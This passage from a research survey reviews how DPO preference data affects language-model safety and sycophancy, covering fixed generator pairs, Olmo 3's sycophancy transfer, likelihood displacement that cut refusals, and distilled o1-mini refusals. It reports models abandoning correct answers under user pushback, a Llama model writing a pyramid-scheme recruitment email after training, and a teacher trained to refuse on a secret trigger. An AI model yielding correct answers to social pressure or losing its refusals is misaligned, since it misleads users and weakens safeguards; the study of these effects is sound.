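| Tülu 3 pool | 95.6 | 79.1 | 87.3 | |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 96.3 | 74.7 | 85.5 | 57.6 / 71.1 |

All four datasets lowered average safety, and nearly all of the loss was on jailbreaks. Two of the fixed pairs lowered safety less than the Tülu 3 data did, but the third, which had matched Tülu 3 on general benchmarks, lowered it more.

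The density ratio explains that third pair well. Qwen 2.5 3B is easier to jailbreak than the 1.5B model, so preferring its responses pushes the target in an unsafe direction. Geng and colleagues give the same explanation. But the Llama pair doesn't fit, because Llama 3.2 3B resists jailbreaks better than the 1B model and the target still lost eight points.

Geng and colleagues suspect the problem lies in the prompts, which all four datasets share. If few of the prompts produce responses that differ in safety, a model can learn little about safety from the pairs.

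In their figures, safety also fell most where general ability rose most. In the order of the table, the four datasets brought the benchmark average to 59.3, 61.1, 63.0 and 63.4, while the safety average fell from each dataset to the next. The weakest Qwen pair may look safest because it changed the target least. Four datasets are too few to establish a trade-off, but they give little reason to think that fixed pairs are safer than a pool when both improve the target equally.

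The scores on unsafe requests also obscure opposite changes on two benchmarks. HarmBench refusals fell by 0.7 to 3.5 points, while XSTest scores rose by 0.2 to 2.9. The target model already refused almost 99% of HarmBench requests before DPO, so this experiment could hardly have detected an increase there.

### Olmo 3's preference data

The Allen Institute for AI adopted delta learning for Olmo 3, a family of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe using it for both the reasoning and chat models. For the chat models, they added multi-turn conversations and adjusted response lengths to encourage concise answers. They released the training data and the checkpoint from every stage.

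The 7B chat model's preference data has three parts:

- 125,000 fixed pairs, with Qwen3-32B writing the chosen responses and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected ones
- 125,000 pairs that GPT-4.1 selected from the responses of 23 open models
- 10,000 pairs of conversations with several turns

These numbers come from Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, who used the released checkpoints to find where in training the model had become sycophantic. They measured one form of sycophancy, giving up a correct answer because the user objects. After the model answered a factual multiple-choice question, a user challenged the answer with one of 11 messages, such as "Are you sure?" or "That's wrong! Try again." Every model in the study had answered all 1,000 questions correctly on the first turn.

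The model gave up its correct answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO, and the rate stayed about the same through the reinforcement learning that followed. Blank and colleagues repeated the DPO stage with parts of the data. Training on the GPT-4.1 pairs alone produced a rate of 21%, and training on the fixed pairs alone produced 38%, more than the full mixture.

The comparison was repeated on Tülu 3, whose original pool data had reduced sycophancy from 11% to 7%. Keeping the prompts but replacing the responses with ones from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B raised sycophancy to 27%. Because the prompts were the same, they can't explain the increase.

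The effect depends on the kind of challenge. When the user named a specific wrong answer, the SFT checkpoint already gave in 97% of the time, and DPO made no real difference.

### Predicting sycophancy from the two generators

Qwen3-32B gives up correct answers 13.6% of the time, and Qwen3-0.6B only 0.6%. If DPO learns the density ratio, this difference should carry over to the target. Blank and colleagues tested the idea by training Olmo 3's SFT checkpoint on 15 pairs of generators from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and OLMo 2 families. They compared each trained model's sycophancy with

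$$\ln\frac{s_C}{s_R}$$

Here $s_C$ is how often the chosen generator abandons a correct answer, and $s_R$ is how often the rejected generator does. This quantity explained 76% of the variation between the trained models ($R^2 = 0.76$). The judged data fitted the same trend once the researchers averaged the rates of all the models that generated its chosen and rejected responses.

Four pairs that they trained in both directions show how much the labels matter:

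| Chosen / rejected generator | Generators' sycophancy | Trained model's sycophancy | With the labels reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B / Qwen3-0.6B | 13.6% / 0.6% | 38.1% | 0.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B / Llama 3.2 1B | 44.9% / 24.2% | 22.2% | 5.1% |
| OLMo 2 32B / OLMo 2 7B | 27.1% / 46.4% | 11.9% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-14B / Qwen3-4B | 5.3% / 6.7% | 24.5% | 6.6% |

The paper's text gives 35% instead of 38.1% for Olmo 3's own pair. Either figure is more than twice the rate of the more sycophantic generator. As with the bold headings, the trained model far exceeded the model whose responses it was learning to prefer.

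The OLMo 2 pair is the most convincing case. Its larger model is less sycophantic, and preferring its responses left the trained model's sycophancy rate slightly below the starting 12.5%, while preferring the smaller model's raised it. So the transfer doesn't simply follow model size.

The last row of the table is an exception. Qwen3-14B is slightly less sycophantic than Qwen3-4B, but preferring its responses doubled the target's sycophancy, and preferring the 4B model's responses halved it. Sycophancy rates on this test evidently don't capture everything that passes from the generators to the target, and another difference between the larger and smaller Qwen models may matter too.

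Reversing the labels doesn't solve the problem either. The model trained to prefer Qwen3-0.6B over Qwen3-32B almost never gave in, but its score on the full MMLU test fell from 56% to 39%. Part of that drop came from answers so long that the test cut them off before the model named an option.

Six other training methods that contrast good and bad responses produced similar results, with sycophancy rates between 32% and 45%. SFT on the chosen responses alone led to a rate of 21%, so less than half of the increase came from imitation.

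### No sycophantic examples to remove

Blank and colleagues looked for a few thousand bad examples that could have caused the problem and that the developers could have deleted, but they found none. Only 4% of the data has more than one turn, and only 11 conversations include a user correcting a fact. In those 11, the user was right, or at least asking for something reasonable, and both responses accepted what the user said or asked for.

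A more general preference for agreement does not appear to explain the result. A model judge rated how far each response endorsed the user's position, and agreement was slightly less common in chosen responses (5.9%) than in rejected ones (6.4%). When only one of the two responses accepted a false premise, it was the chosen one in 10.6% of cases. Individually, the pairs look as if they should make a model less sycophantic.

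Filtering the training pairs also failed. The researchers computed how the model's internal activations on the challenge questions changed between SFT and DPO, then ranked the pairs by how closely the difference between chosen and rejected responses matched the direction of that change. Deleting the 60,000 highest-ranked pairs did not reduce sycophancy. In earlier work, deleting 30,000 pairs had reduced a different unwanted behavior by 63%.

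Another attempt used logit-linear selection, a method for finding ordinary preference pairs that make a model act as if it had a particular system prompt. For a system prompt $s$, the method gives each response the score

$$\Delta(x,y)=\log\pi(y\mid x,s)-\log\pi(y\mid x)$$

which is higher if the system prompt makes the response more likely. It then favors pairs whose chosen response scores well above the rejected one. Blank and colleagues used a system prompt about yielding to social pressure and trained on the 25,000 top-ranked fixed pairs. With Olmo 3's training settings, the resulting model was no more sycophantic than one trained on 25,000 random pairs. The same method did work on an older dataset that didn't use fixed pairs.

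Sycophancy rose with the amount of data, from 14% after 10,000 random fixed pairs to 27% after 50,000 and 33% after 100,000. This is what one would expect if every pair carried a little of the signal.

Blank and colleagues relate their finding to subliminal learning, in which a model passes on a trait through seemingly unrelated training data. Researchers demonstrated it in controlled settings, using data cleaned of any reference to the trait. Olmo 3's data came from a real developer's pipeline and was not cleaned in this way, which makes the result more relevant in practice but the mechanism harder to isolate.

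### The missing test on refusals

The derivation applies to refusals as well as sycophancy. If it holds, the logarithm of the ratio of the two generators' refusal rates should predict how the target's refusal rate changes. No published study appears to have tested this with DPO. Geng and colleagues' safety results come closest, but they cover only three pairs and a target that already refused nearly every plainly harmful request.

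Refusal may differ from sycophancy, which spread without any visible examples. Refusals are visible in the data, so a developer can count them on each side and correct an imbalance on harmful prompts. But a slight tendency to refuse could perhaps spread as sycophancy did, through pairs on unrelated subjects, and counting refusals would then not reveal it.

*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) offers some evidence against hidden transfer, although it studied imitation instead of preference training. The researchers trained a teacher model to refuse whenever a secret trigger appeared and to behave normally otherwise. A student trained on the teacher's written responses picked up little or none of this behavior, while one trained on the teacher's full probabilities for every next word picked up much more. Preference data contains only written responses, but a contrast between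 two generators can amplify differences that imitation would leave small, as Blank and colleagues found for sycophancy, so it remains unclear whether preference training would cause hidden transfer.

### How well style predicts the label

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, worked out how much a single habit of style gives away about which response is the chosen one. Let $p_f(C)$ be the share of the chosen generator's responses that have some feature $f$, such as a bulleted list, and $p_f(R)$ the same share for the rejected generator. Someone who knew only whether each response had the feature could pick out the chosen response with accuracy

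$$\mathrm{Acc}_f=\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{2}\,\big|p_f(C)-p_f(R)\big|$$

In the fixed pair of Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B, the larger model apologizes in 61% of its refusals and the smaller in 14%. When both refuse a prompt, only the chosen refusal contains an apology 52.5% of the time (0.61 × 0.86), and only the rejected one does 5.5% of the time (0.14 × 0.39). In the remaining 42% of cases, both or neither apologize, so a guess is right half the time. Picking the refusal that apologizes, and guessing otherwise, therefore identifies the chosen one in 52.5% + 21% = 73.5% of cases, which matches the formula.

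Refusal is also a feature, but in the earlier example, where the generators refused 70% and 75% of the time, it predicts the label with only 52.5% accuracy. The apology would be much more useful for reducing a model's loss quickly.

More data doesn't help, because the two generators differ in the same ways however many pairs they produce. An overall average can also hide these differences. If the larger model uses more lists than the smaller one in answers about chemistry but fewer in answers about law, the differences may cancel out in the average, but the target model can still learn both.

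With a pool of models, the accuracy depends on the average difference between chosen and rejected responses across the pool. A model's habit then appears in the chosen response in some pairs and in the rejected response in others. The habit doesn't help predict which response was chosen if the judge ignores it and it is unrelated to quality. Either condition can fail, since judges can favor certain habits regardless of quality and better models may happen to write longer answers.

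Curci and colleagues checked this on answers to GSM8K, a set of school math problems. They trained a classifier using only 11 formatting features of each answer, such as bold text or numbered lists. It ranked a chosen response above a rejected one 83% of the time for one fixed pair and every time for another. Wang and colleagues' classifier had separated GPT-4o's responses from the targets' almost as well, but it could also use the content.

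### Fixed pairs against pools

To test whether the clues harm training, Curci and colleagues reused the prompts from a preference dataset made for OLMo 2 1B, in which a judge had ranked responses from many models. They generated new responses with fixed pairs of models. They also built a version with nine generators and no judge, sorting the generators into three tiers by benchmark score and always choosing the response from the higher tier.

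The table shows the change in each target's average over seven general benchmarks, in percentage points.

| Target | Pool with a judge | Average of five fixed pairs | Nine generators, no judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | +3.18 | +0.55 | +1.45 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +3.83 | +0.82 | +2.00 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | +2.64 | +0.15 | +0.54 |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | +0.52 | +0.14 | +0.06 |

The judged pool beat the average fixed pair on every target. Two further targets, tested only with Qwen3-4B over Qwen3-0.6B, also did better with the judged pool. Adding generators reduced the difference for three of the four targets, mostly by improving instruction-following scores.

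During training, the targets were about 27 percentage points more accurate at telling chosen from rejected responses on the fixed pairs, but learned less that was useful. Curci and colleagues take this as a sign that the targets were exploiting style. The evidence is indirect, because they didn't remove the stylistic features to see if the results improved. The nine-generator version also changed the quality of the responses, not just their variety.

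Curci and colleagues set $\beta$ at 5 or 10, but their loss divides it by the number of tokens in the response. For a 500-token response, a $\beta$ of 5 acts like one of 0.01 on the response as a whole. This is looser than the 0.1 in the earlier example, so shortcuts are easier to exploit than that example might suggest.

### Why the two studies disagree

Geng and colleagues found that a fixed pair performed as well as a judged pool, but Curci and colleagues found that fixed pairs performed much worse. The choice of benchmarks doesn't explain the difference. Even without AlpacaEval 2, a test of chat responses on which the target model's score tripled, Geng and colleagues' fixed pair and the Tülu 3 data improved the average equally, by about 4.3 points.

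The closest comparison is between two sizes of OLMo 2, both at the SFT stage. Geng and colleagues raised the 7B model's score from 50.0 to 55.0 by training it to prefer responses from Qwen 2.5 3B over those from Qwen 2.5 1.5B. The model's original judged data gave 54.8. Curci and colleagues trained the 1B model on five fixed pairs, and the average fell by 0.14 points, whereas the original data raised it by 4.80.

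Part of the reason may be that some of the rejected responses were too good for such a small target. In two of the five pairs, they came from the finished chat version of OLMo 2 1B, which solves 67% of GSM8K's problems, while the target solved 52%. In another, they came from Gemma 2 9B, which solves 80%. Training against these responses would suppress good answers, much as Geng and colleagues saw when they paired Qwen's 72B and 32B models. All three pairs made the target worse, by 0.4 to 0.9 points. The other two pairs, which used Qwen3-0.6B for the rejected responses, improved the target by less than a point, so this can't be the whole explanation.

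The targets also differed in how easily training damaged them. Curci and colleagues found that a learning rate of 1e-6 often damaged their targets on fixed pairs, and the best rate was frequently a tenth of that. A lower rate prevents damage but also limits improvement. Blank and colleagues used the higher rate on Olmo 3 7B with a fixed pair and saw no loss of accuracy on MMLU.

Most of Curci and colleagues' targets were finished chat models, which had less to gain from any preference data. Fixed pairs therefore seem to work best when the target has 7 or 8 billion parameters and has had SFT but no preference training, and when the model that generates the rejected responses is clearly weaker than the target. Olmo 3 fits that description. Its developers also mixed fixed pairs with judged ones and, according to Curci and colleagues, found the two kinds of data complementary.

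None of Curci and colleagues' benchmarks measures safety, but their formula also applies to safety data. The problem could be worse there, because two refusals of the same request often differ mainly in style.

### A safety-tuned model and its uncensored variant

Developers can also choose two generators that differ mainly in safety. Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2025) did this in *QA-LIGN* to create a baseline for their training method. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote the chosen responses to 1,600 harmful prompts, and an uncensored variant, fine-tuned to answer harmful requests, wrote the rejected ones. The two models are the same size and had most of their training in common, so they should share many habits.

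The uncensored variant was also the target, so this is a direct pairing like Wang and colleagues', but with more reliable labels. The chosen response should nearly always be the safer one, because the prompts are all harmful and the target rarely refuses.

Dineen and colleagues trained one model for 100 steps and another for 800 steps with smaller batches, so the second was trained on about twice as many pairs in total. Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies responses as safe or unsafe, scored the results. The first five rows give attack success rates.

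| Test | Before DPO | 100 steps | 800 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 91.2% | 82.2% | 56.2% |
| StrongREJECT | 78.3% | 48.9% | 25.8% |
| SORRY-Bench | 63.6% | 58.0% | 32.4% |
| HarmBench, plain requests | 80.3% | 70.3% | 49.7% |
| HarmBench, AutoDAN jailbreaks | 92.7% | 93.0% | 80.3% |
| Refusals of harmless prompts | 5.0% | 4.8% | 6.5% |

The longer training made the model much safer on every test, but it still gave unsafe answers to more than half of AdvBench's requests. A real run can therefore stop far short of the optimum. If, hypothetically, the Instruct model refused 95% of the training prompts and the uncensored model refused 10%, the ideal trained model would refuse practically all of them.

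The fixed pair was not especially efficient either, even with correct labels and similar generators. The QA-LIGN method, which uses reinforcement learning on the target's own responses and a detailed list of safety questions, lowered the AdvBench result to 34.5% in 100 steps. It differs from the baseline in too many ways to tell which one was responsible. Dineen and colleagues also didn't train the same target on pairs from less closely related models, so they didn't measure the benefit of using two versions of one model.

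The results on harmless prompts are more encouraging. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct refused 18.7% of the harmless requests in a sample from OR-Bench, a test designed to provoke over-refusal. The target refused 1.3% before training and 2.7% after 800 steps. It learned to refuse from Llama without picking up much of its over-refusal, probably because the training prompts were all harmful and the data contained no refusals of harmless requests.

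## Self-generated pairs that lowered refusal rates

Self-generated data can make a model less safe, although it produced the safest version of each of the six models that Wang and colleagues trained. In an earlier experiment, from October 2024, Razin and colleagues used DPO to train two chat models, each on pairs of its own responses, and labeled a refusal as chosen whenever the other response complied. Both models then refused far fewer harmful requests. Most of the pairs consisted of two refusals and so contained almost no information about safety, but DPO still raised the probability of one refusal relative to the other.

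### The SORRY-Bench experiment

Razin and colleagues trained two models that already refused most harmful requests, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2B-IT. They took 435 unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench, used 85% for training and kept the rest for testing. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt, and SORRY-Bench's judge model marked each response as a refusal or not. When both responses were refusals or neither was, a reward model called PairRM chose between them.

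The target models trained for one epoch with $\beta = 0.1$. With about 370 training prompts and 32 pairs per update, that is only about a dozen updates.

| Target | Refusal rate before DPO | Refusal rate after DPO | Change in log-probability of chosen responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% | −48.1 |
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% | −59.2 |

These results are from the training prompts, but refusals fell by similar amounts on the test prompts. A trade-off with helpfulness can't explain the drop, because no pair ranked an answer above a refusal.

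In one case, a user asked for an email recruiting retired women into a healthcare pyramid scheme. Llama's two original responses were both short refusals that ended with the same offer of other help. After Llama was trained to prefer one of them, it wrote the email.

The last column of the table helps explain why refusal rates fell. A change of −48 means that a typical chosen response became around $10^{21}$ times less probable. Razin and colleagues call this likelihood displacement, in which the average log-probability of the chosen responses falls even as the training loss falls. The lost probability has to go to other responses, which is harmless if they are about as good as the chosen one but dangerous if they mean the opposite.

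### Why preferring "No" to "Never" can produce "Yes"

Displacement can occur even with one prompt and one-word answers. Razin and colleagues asked small models whether they would say a particular statement, then trained them with DPO to prefer one word to another. When OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01. After five training steps, the probability of "Yes" had risen by an average of 40 percentage points.

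The cause lies in how a model scores its next token. It turns the text so far into a list of numbers called a hidden embedding, $h$. Each token $z$ in the vocabulary has a list of its own, $W_z$, and its score is the inner product $\langle W_z, h\rangle$. Tokens with higher scores are more probable. To raise "No" relative to "Never", training moves $h$ in the direction

$$W_{\text{No}} - W_{\text{Never}}$$

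This changes the score of every token in the vocabulary, in proportion to

$$\langle W_z,\; W_{\text{No}} - W_{\text{Never}}\rangle$$

In an invented two-dimensional example, the first number represents agreement (negative for denial) and the second emphasis. The training direction is then $(-2,0)-(-3,1)=(1,-1)$. The table shows the effect of moving $h$ by half that vector.

| Token | Vector | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
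|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (−2, 0) | −1 | 85% | 68% |
| Never | (−3, 1) | −2 | 10% | 3% |
| Yes | (2, 0) | +1 | 5% | 29% |

DPO has achieved its objective, since "No" is now 23 times as probable as "Never", up from 8.5 times. But both words express denial, and "Never" expresses it more strongly, so subtracting the vector for "Never" from the vector for "No" leaves a direction that points away from denial and towards "Yes".

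Training also changes the token vectors, which directly favors "No". Razin and colleagues prove that if $h$ stays fixed, training on a single pair like this one never makes the chosen token less probable. The displacement therefore comes from changes in $h$.

OLMo-1B's swing to "Yes" had reversed by step 25, when nearly all the probability was on "no" with a leading space, a variant of "No". Gemma-2B hardly moved towards "yes" in most runs. Training of the SORRY-Bench models may have stopped at a similarly early point, after a dozen or so updates, but the experiment doesn't show whether longer training would have restored their refusals.

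### The CHES score

For longer responses, displacement also depends on the hidden embeddings at every position in the text. Razin and colleagues derived a measure of similarity from this, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \Big\langle \sum_k h^w_k,\; \sum_k h^l_k \Big\rangle - \Big\lVert \sum_k h^w_k \Big\rVert^2$$

Here $h^w_k$ is the target's hidden embedding just before the $k$-th token of the chosen response, and $h^l_k$ is the corresponding embedding for the rejected response. The first term measures how much the two responses' embeddings overlap, and the second subtracts the chosen response's overlap with itself. A higher score means the pair is more similar and predicts a larger fall in the chosen response's probability.

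The exact theory gives each pair of positions its own weight, which can be negative. CHES simplifies this by setting every weight to one, which Razin and colleagues justify by finding that, on average, more than 69% of the weights were positive. They tested the score by training models on sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different levels of CHES. Training on sets with higher scores reduced the probability of the chosen responses more, while training on low-scoring sets increased it. Two simpler measures, the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other and the similarity of their final hidden embeddings, did not predict these changes.

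CHES also rises when the rejected response is longer than the chosen one. For the safety experiment, Razin and colleagues therefore used a version that averages over each response's tokens instead of summing.

### Training on two refusals

On more than 70% of the SORRY-Bench prompts, both of the target's responses were refusals. Llama's overall refusal rate of 74.4% then leaves little room for pairs with one refusal and one answer. If 70% of the pairs have two refusals, those pairs account for 70 of the 74.4 points. Each mixed pair adds half as much, so at most 8.8% of the pairs can be mixed. (This is approximate, because the model wrote the training responses at a slightly more random setting than the test responses.)

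Pairs of two refusals and pairs of two answers generally had higher CHES scores than mixed pairs. Razin and colleagues also trained on each of these two kinds separately. Refusal rates fell in both cases, much as they had with the full dataset, so either kind can lower refusal rates without the other.

The labels on the tied pairs hardly mattered, since choosing between the two refusals at random led to similar results. This is surprising given Pan and colleagues' formula for the ideal DPO model. With random labels, the chosen and rejected refusals come from the same distribution, so under this formula the pairs should leave the model unchanged, which Pan and colleagues describe as a lack of learning signal. But the formula applies to whole distributions, and here each prompt had only one pair. DPO can reduce the loss on that pair by separating the two refusals, whichever one the label favors,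 and this also changes the probabilities of other responses.

Pan and colleagues also prove that DPO doesn't change the probability of a good response that never appears in the data. This holds for a model that can adjust each response separately, but a neural network uses the same parameters for all of them. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that training on one pair also raised the probability of responses similar in meaning to the chosen one. With many pairs, these side effects interfered with one another, and the paper suggests this is another cause of displacement.

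### Three remedies

Razin and colleagues tried three ways to prevent the drop in refusals. The first kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. The second kept all the pairs but added an SFT term for the chosen response:

$$\mathrm{loss} = \mathrm{loss}_{\mathrm{DPO}} - \lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the SFT term. It was 1 for Gemma and 0.1 for Llama, the values that gave the most refusals on the training prompts.

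The third remedy replaced the self-generated responses with responses from SORRY-Bench. A varied set of models had written these, and people had labeled each one as a refusal or not. For each prompt, Razin and colleagues randomly picked a refusal as the chosen response and a non-refusal as the rejected one.

| Training | Change in log-probability of chosen responses, Gemma | Same, Llama | Effect on refusals |
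|---|---|---|---|
| All self-generated pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | large drop |
| 5% least similar pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 | larger increase than with the SFT term |
| All pairs with an SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 | no drop |
| Human-labeled responses from other models | +54.6 | +24.9 | no drop |

Filtering worked even though the chosen responses still became much less probable. The models presumably moved from those exact refusals to other refusals. Displacement alone is therefore not a reliable warning sign, because its effect on safety depends on which responses become more probable.

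The filtered set had only about 18 pairs for each model. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs also worked, but keeping more made refusal rates drop again. Filtering reduces the number of updates as well as improving the pairs, so part of the benefit could come from training less. Less training can't explain all of it, because refusals increased.

Other models had written every response in the human-labeled data, so its mismatch with the target model was large. Training on it still avoided the drop in refusal rates that the target's own responses had caused, probably because every pair contrasted a refusal with an answer. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because Razin and colleagues chose the highest learning rate that kept training stable on each dataset, and the rate for the human-labeled data was a fifth of the rate for the self-generated data. A lower rate makes updates smaller, which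 would also reduce displacement.

Later papers address displacement by changing the training method. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the penalty that keeps the target close to the reference model. The new loss reduced displacement, but the experiments cover few models and datasets, and the paper derives a necessary condition that it does not prove sufficient. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) keeps DPO for most of the data and uses a separate method, ComPO, for pairs with similar responses. The paper notes that several groups blame such pairs for displacement but measure similarity differently.

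### Why the same kind of data was safest elsewhere

The two findings on self-generated data may be compatible. Razin and colleagues compared each model with itself before DPO, whereas Wang and colleagues compared data sources and gave no results from before DPO. Self-generated pairs could have made Wang and colleagues' models less safe, but by a smaller amount than data from other sources did. The experiments also differ in ways that affect how many pairs contrast a refusal with an answer.

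| | Razin and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | finished chat models | base models after SFT |
| Refusal rate before DPO | 74% and 81% | not reported |
| Training prompts | about 370 | 10,000 |
| Responses per prompt | two | several |
| Choice of pair | refusal over answer, with PairRM for ties | highest over lowest reward-model score |
| Passes through the data | one | three |
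| Safety test | refusals on SORRY-Bench | GPT-4o's harm scores on AdvBench |

Sampling more responses makes a contrast more likely. If the target refuses a prompt with probability $p$ and writes $n$ independent responses, the chance of getting at least one refusal and at least one answer is

$$1-p^n-(1-p)^n$$

| Chance of refusing the prompt | Two responses | Four responses | Eight responses |
|---|---|---|---|
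| 50% | 50% | 88% | 99% |
| 75% | 38% | 68% | 90% |
| 95% | 10% | 19% | 34% |
| 99% | 2% | 4% | 8% |

If a reward model scores refusals of harmful prompts above answers, pairing its highest- and lowest-scored responses would produce a useful pair from each of these mixed sets. With only two responses, there is only one possible pair. But extra samples help much less when the target almost always refuses. Developers could create the contrast another way, for example by prompting the target to write its own refusals.

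Wang and colleagues' target models probably also refused less often before DPO. Their safety examples for SFT came from PKU-SafeRLHF, and Kumar and colleagues found that most of that dataset's chosen responses are unsafe. If the models had learned to imitate such responses, they would have complied with many of the training prompts, and the reward model would have had both refusals and compliant responses to choose from. This explanation and the effect of the larger number of samples are both inferences. Nobody appears to have varied the starting refusal rate and the number of samples separately.

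The explanation fits Wang and colleagues' suggestion that pairs with too little contrast may carry little safety signal. Razin and colleagues' double refusals are an extreme case. But Wang and colleagues' classifier detects differences that recur across a dataset, while CHES compares the responses within one pair. If the chosen refusal always apologized and the rejected one never did, the classifier could separate them easily, even though each pair might have a high CHES score.

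A clear contrast doesn't guarantee success either: Menezes and colleagues' small Portuguese model had one in every pair and still didn't learn to refuse.

### When a model's own responses help

Outside safety, the value of self-generated data seems to depend on how good the target model already is. *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared self-generated responses with UltraFeedback's existing responses from other models, using the same prompts and labeling all the pairs with PairRM. The table shows the change in each model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, in percentage points.

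| Target | UltraFeedback responses | Self-generated responses | Boundary score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | +3.1 | +9.5 | 0.62 |
| Zephyr-7B after SFT | +12.7 | +5.6 | 0.40 |
| Zephyr-7B after one round on UltraFeedback responses | +3.0 | +12.5 | 0.66 |
| Phi-2 | +0.2 | −1.6 | 0.23 |

Sun and colleagues explain this with two stages. A weak target rarely writes a good response, so it first needs varied examples from elsewhere. Once it can write good responses, choosing among its own responses works better. To find out which stage a target has reached, they use PairRM to compare its responses with the existing ones for the same prompts. The boundary score is the share of comparisons that the target's responses win, and they recommend self-generated data when it is above 0.5.

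The score correctly predicted the better source for all four rows of the table, but it failed for Zephyr after a round of training on the model's own responses. The score was then 0.58, which predicted that Zephyr's own responses would be the better source, but they improved the model by only 5.5 points, compared with 8.5 for UltraFeedback's.

In another test, Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote all the responses used to train Zephyr. These were better than UltraFeedback's but less varied. When used first, they improved Zephyr by 5.4 points, compared with 12.7 for UltraFeedback. After Zephyr had trained for one round on UltraFeedback, they improved it by 8.6 points, compared with 3.0 for more UltraFeedback data. So part of the apparent advantage of the target's own text comes from better text, although Zephyr's own responses produced the largest gain at that stage, 12.5 points.

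The stage account doesn't predict the SORRY-Bench result. In the first round after its starting version, Llama-3-8B-Instruct gained more than any other target from training on its own responses instead of UltraFeedback's. Yet it lost more than half its refusals when Razin and colleagues trained it on its own responses to harmful prompts. A capable model's answers to ordinary questions vary enough in quality for PairRM to choose between them, but its refusals vary much less. A model could therefore be ready for self-generated data in general but not for self-generated safety data.

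### Better chosen responses or a wider gap

Pairs need some contrast, but beyond that, what the chosen response teaches seems to matter more than making the two responses as different as possible. Pan and colleagues varied the quality of the chosen responses and the quality gap within each pair, using general data. At a similar gap, better chosen responses raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 7.1 to 8.7 points, whereas widening the gap with the same chosen responses added only 0.8 to 1.4 points.

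Replacing 10% of the data with the target model's own text raised the result from 34.5 to 39.4 when the chosen responses were good, but only from 25.8 to 27.7 when they were poor. Doubling that share didn't help in either case.

In another experiment, the target model kept writing new rejected responses during training while the chosen responses stayed the same. Pan and colleagues show mathematically that DPO in this setup behaves almost like SFT on the chosen responses when $\beta$ is small. Their results support this: on UltraFeedback, DPO scored 37.6 and SFT scored 35.8. For safety, this would mean that what the target learns depends largely on the quality of the chosen refusals, but none of these tests measured refusals.

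### Handling difficult pairs

Discarding pairs whose responses are similar also discards whatever a model could have learned from the chosen responses. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) divided UltraFeedback pairs into three groups by the difference between the two responses' scores. DPO worked worse as the difference shrank. Their method, MixDPO, therefore trains with DPO on the pairs with larger differences first, then uses SFT on the chosen responses from pairs less than half a point apart.

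MixDPO could suit pairs in which both responses are refusals, since imitating either one teaches the model to refuse. Razin and colleagues' SFT term prevented the drop in refusal rates for a similar reason. But Pang and colleagues tested MixDPO on general chat benchmarks, so its effect on safety is unknown.

Kumar and colleagues applied curriculum learning, which orders training examples from easy to hard, to the filtered safety pairs described earlier. They first had the target answer each prompt, then used a small embedding model to compare its answer $a$ with the two responses in the pair:

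$$m = \cos(a, y_w) - \cos(a, y_l)$$

Each cosine measures how similar two texts are in meaning. A pair is easy if $m$ is high, because the target's answer is already closer to the safe response than to the harmful one.

The full method, Staged-Competence, splits the sorted pairs into three stages. Each stage starts with its easiest pairs and gradually adds harder ones. The model trained in one stage becomes the reference model for the next. The table shows the average share of harmful responses across three targets and three sets of harmful prompts.

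| Training | Harmful responses |
|---|---|
| DPO in random order | 23.5% |
| Easy-to-hard order only | 19.3% |
| Three stages with an updated reference model, random order within each | 19.1% |
| Growing pool of pairs, one stage | 13.9% |
| Staged-Competence | 9.9% |

Order alone therefore accounts for less than a third of the improvement. The growing pool helps more, perhaps because the model sees the easier pairs more often. Across five jailbreak attacks, the average success rate fell from 37.4% with ordinary DPO to 20.9% with the full method. Over-refusal on XSTest stayed at or near zero.

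Much of the average gain comes from Qwen3-8B, where harmful responses fell by 24.8 points, compared with about 8 points for each of the other two targets. Qwen's ordinary DPO results also varied the most between runs, but that variation is too small to explain the difference.

Kumar and colleagues used the target model's own answers only to order the pairs, not to create them, and their filtering had removed every pair with two safe responses. Their main targets had also lost their built-in refusals, unlike the chat models on SORRY-Bench. When they repeated the training on the original versions of the three models, which still had those refusals, Staged-Competence kept the already low rates of harmful responses unchanged or reduced them slightly.

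## Refusals copied from OpenAI's o1-mini

Training a model to imitate another model's refusals can make it less safe. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned three chat models on the answers that OpenAI's o1-mini gave to harmful prompts. One model then gave about four times as many harmful answers as before, another got slightly worse, and the third hardly changed. They used supervised fine-tuning, which has no rejected responses, so the only mismatch was between the model being trained and o1-mini. They didn't train any model on its own refusals for comparison, so the experiment can't show how much of the damage came from that mismatch.

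### The experiment

Distillation means training a student model to reproduce a teacher's output. Zhang, Liu and colleagues chose o1-mini as the teacher because it was safer than all three students and cheap to query. They sent it 28,190 prompts from XSafety, a dataset that covers 14 kinds of harm in ten languages, and used its answers as they were.

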